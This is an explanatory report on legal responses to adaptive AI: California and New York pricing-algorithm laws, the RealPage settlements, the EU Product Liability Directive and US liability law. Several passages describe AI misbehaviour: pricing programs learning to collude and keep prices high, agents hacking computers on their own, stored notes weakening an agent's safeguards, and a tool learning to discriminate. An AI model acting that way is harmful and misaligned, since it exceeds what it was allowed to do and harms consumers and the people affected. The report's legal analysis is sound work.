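California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It covers any "common pricing algorithm". The Act defines this as a methodology "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term (quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke). Competitor data count even if they are public, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The Act prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing somebody to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. At the start of a case, plaintiffs need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible and don't have to rule out independent action.

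The Act does not cover programs that learn independently. A firm's own pricing tool is outside the definition of a common pricing algorithm, as Paul, Weiss notes. Two shops that gave the same language model their rivals' prices might be using one, but a court would still need to find a conspiracy or coercion. An article on Mondaq suggests that the Act might not prohibit anything that was previously legal. The Act's main practical effect is probably that more cases will survive long enough for plaintiffs to see the firms' internal documents.

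New York's law, A1417B, covers only residential rents. It targets software with a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects information such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations can break the law without speaking to another landlord. New York goes further than California by treating the shared software as the agreement. But a program that learns only from one landlord's own flats seems to be outside the law, even if it learns to keep rents high, because it collects nothing from other landlords.

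### What the RealPage settlement covers

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it over alleged agreements to share confidential data and align rents. The complaint, published in the Federal Register as *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), quotes a RealPage executive who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" instead of competing. The case concerns software that people allegedly designed to coordinate prices, which is much easier to fit into existing law than software that learned to collude by itself.

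In May 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement between the Justice Department and RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate rules for running the software and training it. When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competing landlords' confidential data, apart from narrow exceptions. RealPage may train the software on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from leases still in effect. RealPage also had to retrain any model that did not comply, because deleting the data would not have removed what the model had learned from them.

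Other terms constrain the software's design. Any limit on daily changes in the recommended rent must be the same for increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

The settlement still lets the software use each landlord's own data and public information, including advertised rents. Calvano's programs needed only their own profits and their rival's last price, so two landlords' programs could learn to collude while complying with every restriction on data. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a landlord with its own pricing software, leaves the same gap. It prohibits that software from using other companies' confidential data or pooling such data from different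 owners, but lets it use public rents.

Renters sued separately, and in October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million with RealPage and landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Private claims can therefore be expensive for firms even when each customer has lost little, but the renters also alleged collusion between landlords.

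A law covering programs that learn independently to keep prices high would have to ban some outcome or design without requiring proof of an agreement. Fining every firm that failed a regret audit would be harsh while the method is new, since a firm may not know what its program has learned. An authority could instead order the firm to change the program, and fine the firm only if the program's regret stayed high. Future customers would then pay less, but those who had already overpaid would get nothing back.

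## Product liability for systems that keep learning

Liability law aims to compensate people for harm they have already suffered, mainly through two rules. Under negligence, a firm pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts usually judge its care by the harms it could have foreseen. Under strict liability for products, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The choice between these rules matters a great deal for adaptive systems because even a careful manufacturer may be unable to foresee what its product will learn.

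The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that first go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026.

### What the Directive covers

The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new law says that it is, whether it runs on a device or in a data centre, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, so the supplier of a hospital program would be liable for defects in a free model inside it. It is less clear whether the exemption protects a company that publishes an open-weight model, since many such companies keep their training code private and publish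 the weights for business reasons.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, the text prepared for signature), only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, and loss of data that they do not use for work. According to its recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The Directive could therefore help someone injured by an insulin pump or a robotaxi, but not a job applicant whom a recruitment tool rejected because of her race, or a driver who overpaid for petrol. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses an AI agent causes them, which the Directive would not change.

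### When learned behaviour counts as a defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

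This largely answers Scherer's worry that courts might treat a system's later experiences as a superseding cause. If a pump learns from its wearer's readings to give too much insulin, the company cannot easily blame the readings. A court may reduce the award if the wearer was at fault, for example by carelessly ignoring an update, but wearing the pump as intended does not count as fault.

Under a separate recital on offline systems, a manufacturer is not responsible for failures of the internet service, but a product that depends on a connection and becomes unsafe without it may be defective. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to design a good fallback state. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside the one in question, which could help a patient whose alarm came late because a hospital had updated a different system.

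A court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, but this provision works less well for adaptive products. If 10,000 pumps run the same frozen model, one successful claim could help every other wearer. If each pump has learned separately, the company will argue that the claimant's pump no longer resembles the one in the earlier case. That argument should fail if the defect lies in the learning method, which all the pumps share, but it may well succeed if the defect lies in what one pump learned.

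### Updates and the manufacturer's continuing control

Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, which would have helped makers of products that keep learning. The new Directive keeps this defence but removes it for defects caused by software, updates, or a lack of updates needed for safety, if these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates, and the recitals confirm that the exception covers machine-learning algorithms. Liability normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

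The Directive does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates. They are not liable for a missing safety update if they supplied one and the owner did not install it. This should not excuse the pump company in the earlier example, because the company chose to deliver corrections only when the pumps connect each month.

A device that can never receive an update is a harder case. It apparently leaves the manufacturer's control on the day of sale, so the company can return to the old defence and argue that the device learned its dangerous behaviour two years later. The victim's best reply is that the device was defective from the start because it could learn such behaviour without any limit. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports this reply, but recitals are not binding. If courts rejected the reply, a company could, perversely, reduce its liability by removing the means of repairing its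 own product.

### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is difficult for someone whose only evidence is a pump and a hospital bill, so the Directive helps claimants with evidence.

Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents and present the evidence in an understandable form. If it refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

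The presumption that matters most for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. According to the European Union, claimants can qualify without explaining how the AI system works. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

In a hypothetical example, ten out of every 1,000 pump wearers collapse each year for reasons unrelated to their pumps. A fault in the learning method raises the number to 25. The fault caused 15 of the 25 collapses, or 60%, but nobody can tell which ones. If a country's courts normally required 90% certainty, all 25 wearers would lose. The Directive does not specify whether 60% counts as "likely", but if it is enough, all 25 could win, and the company would also pay for the ten collapses it did not cause. That seems less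 unjust than all 25 losing, since only the company could have kept better records.

### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is the main exception to strict liability, and it favours manufacturers of unpredictable products.

The defence that a defect could not have been discovered is narrow, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company knew. Since Shao and colleagues published their experiments on misevolution, the maker of an AI agent can hardly argue that nobody knew an agent's stored notes could weaken its safeguards. Knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control also counts, so a company that can still update a product has reason to follow new research.

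Much will depend on how courts describe the defect. Any competent engineer could have discovered the lack of a dose limit before sale, but perhaps nobody could have discovered a particular interaction between the learning method and a rare illness. The first, broader description seems more faithful to the recital on unexpected behaviour, and the narrower one would leave victims of the most surprising failures without compensation.

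Countries may restrict the defence or drop it. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it and Hungary limits it for medicines, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### When learning creates a new product

The Directive generally uses the test for a substantial modification set by product safety law, such as the AI Act's test for high-risk systems. Under one of its recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification, and the modified product then dates from the moment of the change.

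The ten-year limit on claims starts again when a product's learning substantially modifies it. Suppose a company sells a learning pump in January 2027 and the pump injures somebody in January 2040. The claim is about three years too late, unless learning substantially modified the pump after January 2030. The victim would need a record of when the pump's behaviour changed, and an offline pump may not have one.

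Anyone other than the manufacturer who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. A garage that fits new brakes can easily show that it did not alter the steering. But retraining a neural network may adjust all its weights, so a hospital that retrained a triage program would struggle to identify an unaffected part.

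This rule should not turn every user of a learning product into a manufacturer, because the definition of control includes modifications the manufacturer consents to. A company that sells a program designed to learn from nurses has arguably consented to what the program learns from them, at least while they use it as intended.

### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

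Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from the governing coalition reported that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules apply to apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria was late, and its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

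The delay matters to victims because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but an Austrian injured by a new product in January may still have a weaker claim than a German.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped with claims that require proof of fault, including some for discrimination. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew it because national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight, according to the Commission. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of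 the European Parliament called for the directive's return and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. That member overlooked the difference between punishment and compensation. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that fines under the Act do not compensate anybody.

### Foreseeability in American law

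In the US, product liability is mostly state law, and foreseeability matters more. A negligence claim generally fails if a reasonable firm could not have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design. For a design defect, many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. If a pump learns in the way its designers intended but learns something harmful, the problem looks more like a design defect, so the victim may have to argue about what the designers could have foreseen.

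Recent suits show that courts will apply these rules to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that her product liability claims could proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The case later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Neither case depended on what a system had learned after sale.

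The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits of this kind instead of new safety rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which experts doubt that existing law is adequate. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a computer by itself. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, with nobody liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable even if they had taken reasonable care, which would cover unexpected behaviour much better.

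Other scholars think the novelty is exaggerated. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs targeted changes rather than an overhaul. He sees difficulties mainly with very complex systems and with systems that largely benefit people other than the firms paying for them. For example, if a driverless car prevents ten crashes and causes one, its maker pays for the one but earns nothing from the strangers it spared, so full liability might discourage a useful product.

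Herbosch compares uncertainty about what an AI system caused with medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Some American courts award damages in such cases in proportion to the chance the patient lost. If a court applied the same method to the 25 wearers who collapsed, each would receive 60% of a full award, and the company would pay the equivalent of 15 full awards, exactly the harm it caused. But the court could only calculate the 60% from records of many similar pumps, and there would be no such records for a fault that developed in one pump alone.

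He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make liability for it strict. This is promising for data the developer chose before sale but less convincing for data that arrive afterwards, since a wearer's own blood sugar readings are hard to call a manufacturing flaw.

### Sharkey on liability and approval

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that liability should complement approval by a regulator. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* summarises her case, which is based on medical devices. A regulator knows least about a new technology when it has to decide whether to approve it, and strict rules at that stage could block useful products. Lawsuits, which come later, after failures have occurred, deter carelessness and force the disclosure of information about risks, which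 the regulator can use to revise its rules.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's full premarket approval shields a medical device's manufacturer from most state liability claims. Manufacturers get no such immunity for devices that enter the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, as most AI devices do. Sharkey would let a claim against a fully approved device proceed if it reveals a risk the FDA did not consider.

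Her test suits software that changes. Suppose the agency fully approved a scan-reading program knowing that it would miss 59% of patients with a disease. A claim by a patient whose disease the program missed would not reveal a new risk. But if a later version missed nearly everyone scanned on a new type of machine, the agency would not have weighed that risk, and the claim could go ahead.

But lawsuits provide information slowly and incompletely. Many end in confidential settlements, and a patient may never learn that software contributed to a wrong diagnosis. Sharkey's argument supports using liability alongside approval and monitoring more strongly than it supports replacing them with liability.

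### How liability affects spending on safety

In the standard economic model, a firm buys a precaution if it costs less than the liability it expects to avoid. Suppose a precaution costs $40,000 and reduces the chance of a $10 million harm from 1% to 0.2%. The expected saving is

(0.01 − 0.002) × $10,000,000 = $80,000,

so the firm buys it.

Now suppose the firm has only $2 million in assets. It can't lose more than that, so its expected saving is 0.008 × $2 million = $16,000, and it doesn't buy the precaution. It would need at least $5 million in assets for the precaution to be worth buying. The danger to the public is the same, but the firm would go bankrupt before paying most of the cost.

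Unpredictable behaviour has a similar effect on a rich firm. If the firm has $10 million but foresees a reduction in risk of only 0.1 percentage points, it expects to save $10,000 and declines again. Under negligence, if a court accepted that estimate as reasonable, it would find that the firm had not been careless, and the victim would get nothing. Under strict liability, the victim would receive the full $10 million. The firm makes the same decision under both rules, so strict liability is better at compensating victims of unforeseen harm than at preventing that harm.

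Strict liability can still prevent some of these harms by giving firms a reason to investigate. Suppose the firm's estimate of 0.1 points reflects a one-in-eight chance that the precaution achieves the full 0.8 points and a seven-in-eight chance that it does nothing. A test that would settle the question is worth $5,000 to the firm, because it has a one-in-eight chance of revealing a net saving of $40,000. Under negligence, the firm may prefer not to know, since learning that the precaution works would make the risk foreseeable and oblige the firm to spend $40,000.

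Strict liability may also influence whether a firm makes a product adaptive. A 1% chance of a $10 million harm costs $100,000 on average. If the danger comes from the learning, and learning adds only $60,000 to the firm's profits, the firm can expect to earn more by selling a frozen model. It can reach this conclusion without predicting any particular failure, as long as it knows roughly how often such products fail. It may not know this for a new kind of product.

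### Who should pay for the insurance agent's tool

In Wilf-Townsend's example, an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches a tool to discriminate by race. Discrimination by itself falls outside the new Directive, so the clients would have to rely on discrimination law. In the EU, that law covers services such as insurance and does not always require intent, so the agent could be liable without knowing what the tool had learned.

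Making the agent pay the clients first is reasonable, since the clients know who turned them down. But it is a poor way to prevent discrimination, because the agent cannot easily test the tool. Suppose the software firm that adapted the tool for insurers has 500 customers and could build an automatic check for discrimination for $100,000, or $200 per customer. If each customer hired an auditor for $5,000 instead, the total would be $2.5 million. The original developer might be able to build the check for even less, but it would need to know the rules of every industry that uses its model.

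The software firm should therefore bear most of the final cost, and the agent should be able to recover from the firm any compensation the clients received. But an agent who ignored a warning, or deliberately taught the tool to discriminate, should pay. If the developer promised a safeguard that ordinary use could not erode, and it eroded anyway, the software firm should be able to recover from the developer. Contracts may, however, put the cost back on the agent, who has the least bargaining power. For physical injuries, the Directive prevents manufacturers from using contracts to escape liability to the victim, but no equally general rule protects the agent here.

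American courts have started to consider whether suppliers are liable for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that the supplier of a recruitment tool could be sued as the agent of the employers that used it. That would let victims sue a firm that can correct the tool for everyone.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of firms with too little money to pay for the harm they cause. If the firm with $2 million had to insure against the full $10 million harm, a fair premium would be $100,000 without the precaution and $20,000 with it. The precaution would again save the firm $80,000, so the firm would buy it.

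Insurance discounts encourage precautions only if the insurer can assess the risk and verify the precaution. If the insurer, like the firm, expects a precaution to reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it will offer a discount of just $10,000. Insurers may learn faster than individual firms because they see claims from many of them. But with an adaptive system, the insurer sets its price for one version and may end up covering another. It could require tests after each change, acting as a kind of private regulator, or refuse to cover harm caused by what the system learns.

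Losses that occur together are also hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will very rarely face more than twice that. If all the firms use the same model and a single fault affects them all, there may be no claims for decades and then $10 billion in one year. Copies that learn separately are harder to monitor but might be easier to insure, because their faults would be less likely to appear together unless the shared learning method caused them.

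A compensation fund can pay victims when insurance is missing or inadequate. The Directive allows countries to set one up, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody is liable or the liable firm is insolvent. EU countries already have similar bodies for people injured by uninsured drivers. In the earlier pump example, ten wearers won $20 million in total from a company with $5 million. If the industry had a million pumps in use, a levy of $15 on each would cover the remaining $15 million.

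A flat levy doesn't reward safety, because careful and careless companies pay the same. The fund could charge less for pumps with a hardware dose cap or a reliable record of their changes. It would also have to decide which injuries the pumps caused, which can be as hard for a fund as for a court. A fund therefore works well as a supplement to strict liability when a company is insolvent, but not as a replacement for it while the company can pay.

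### When an offline system keeps no log

An offline pump that overwrites its settings may leave little evidence of how an injury happened. If the law required the pump to have a logging function and it has none, the Directive lets the court presume that it was defective. The AI Act will require logging in high-risk systems, but not until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Where no rule requires a log, a manufacturer that never made one does not breach its duty to disclose evidence, because the duty covers only evidence it has. The victim must then persuade the court that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely, perhaps with only a hospital's blood sugar measurement as evidence.

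A company might therefore decide that a log is more likely to help claimants than to help the company. Courts or legislators could remove the advantage of not keeping one by presuming a defect whenever the company cannot show which version of a product that learns after sale was running at the time of the injury. The company could still rebut the presumption with other evidence, or avoid it by storing a copy of the settings before each change, which would take very little memory in a pump.
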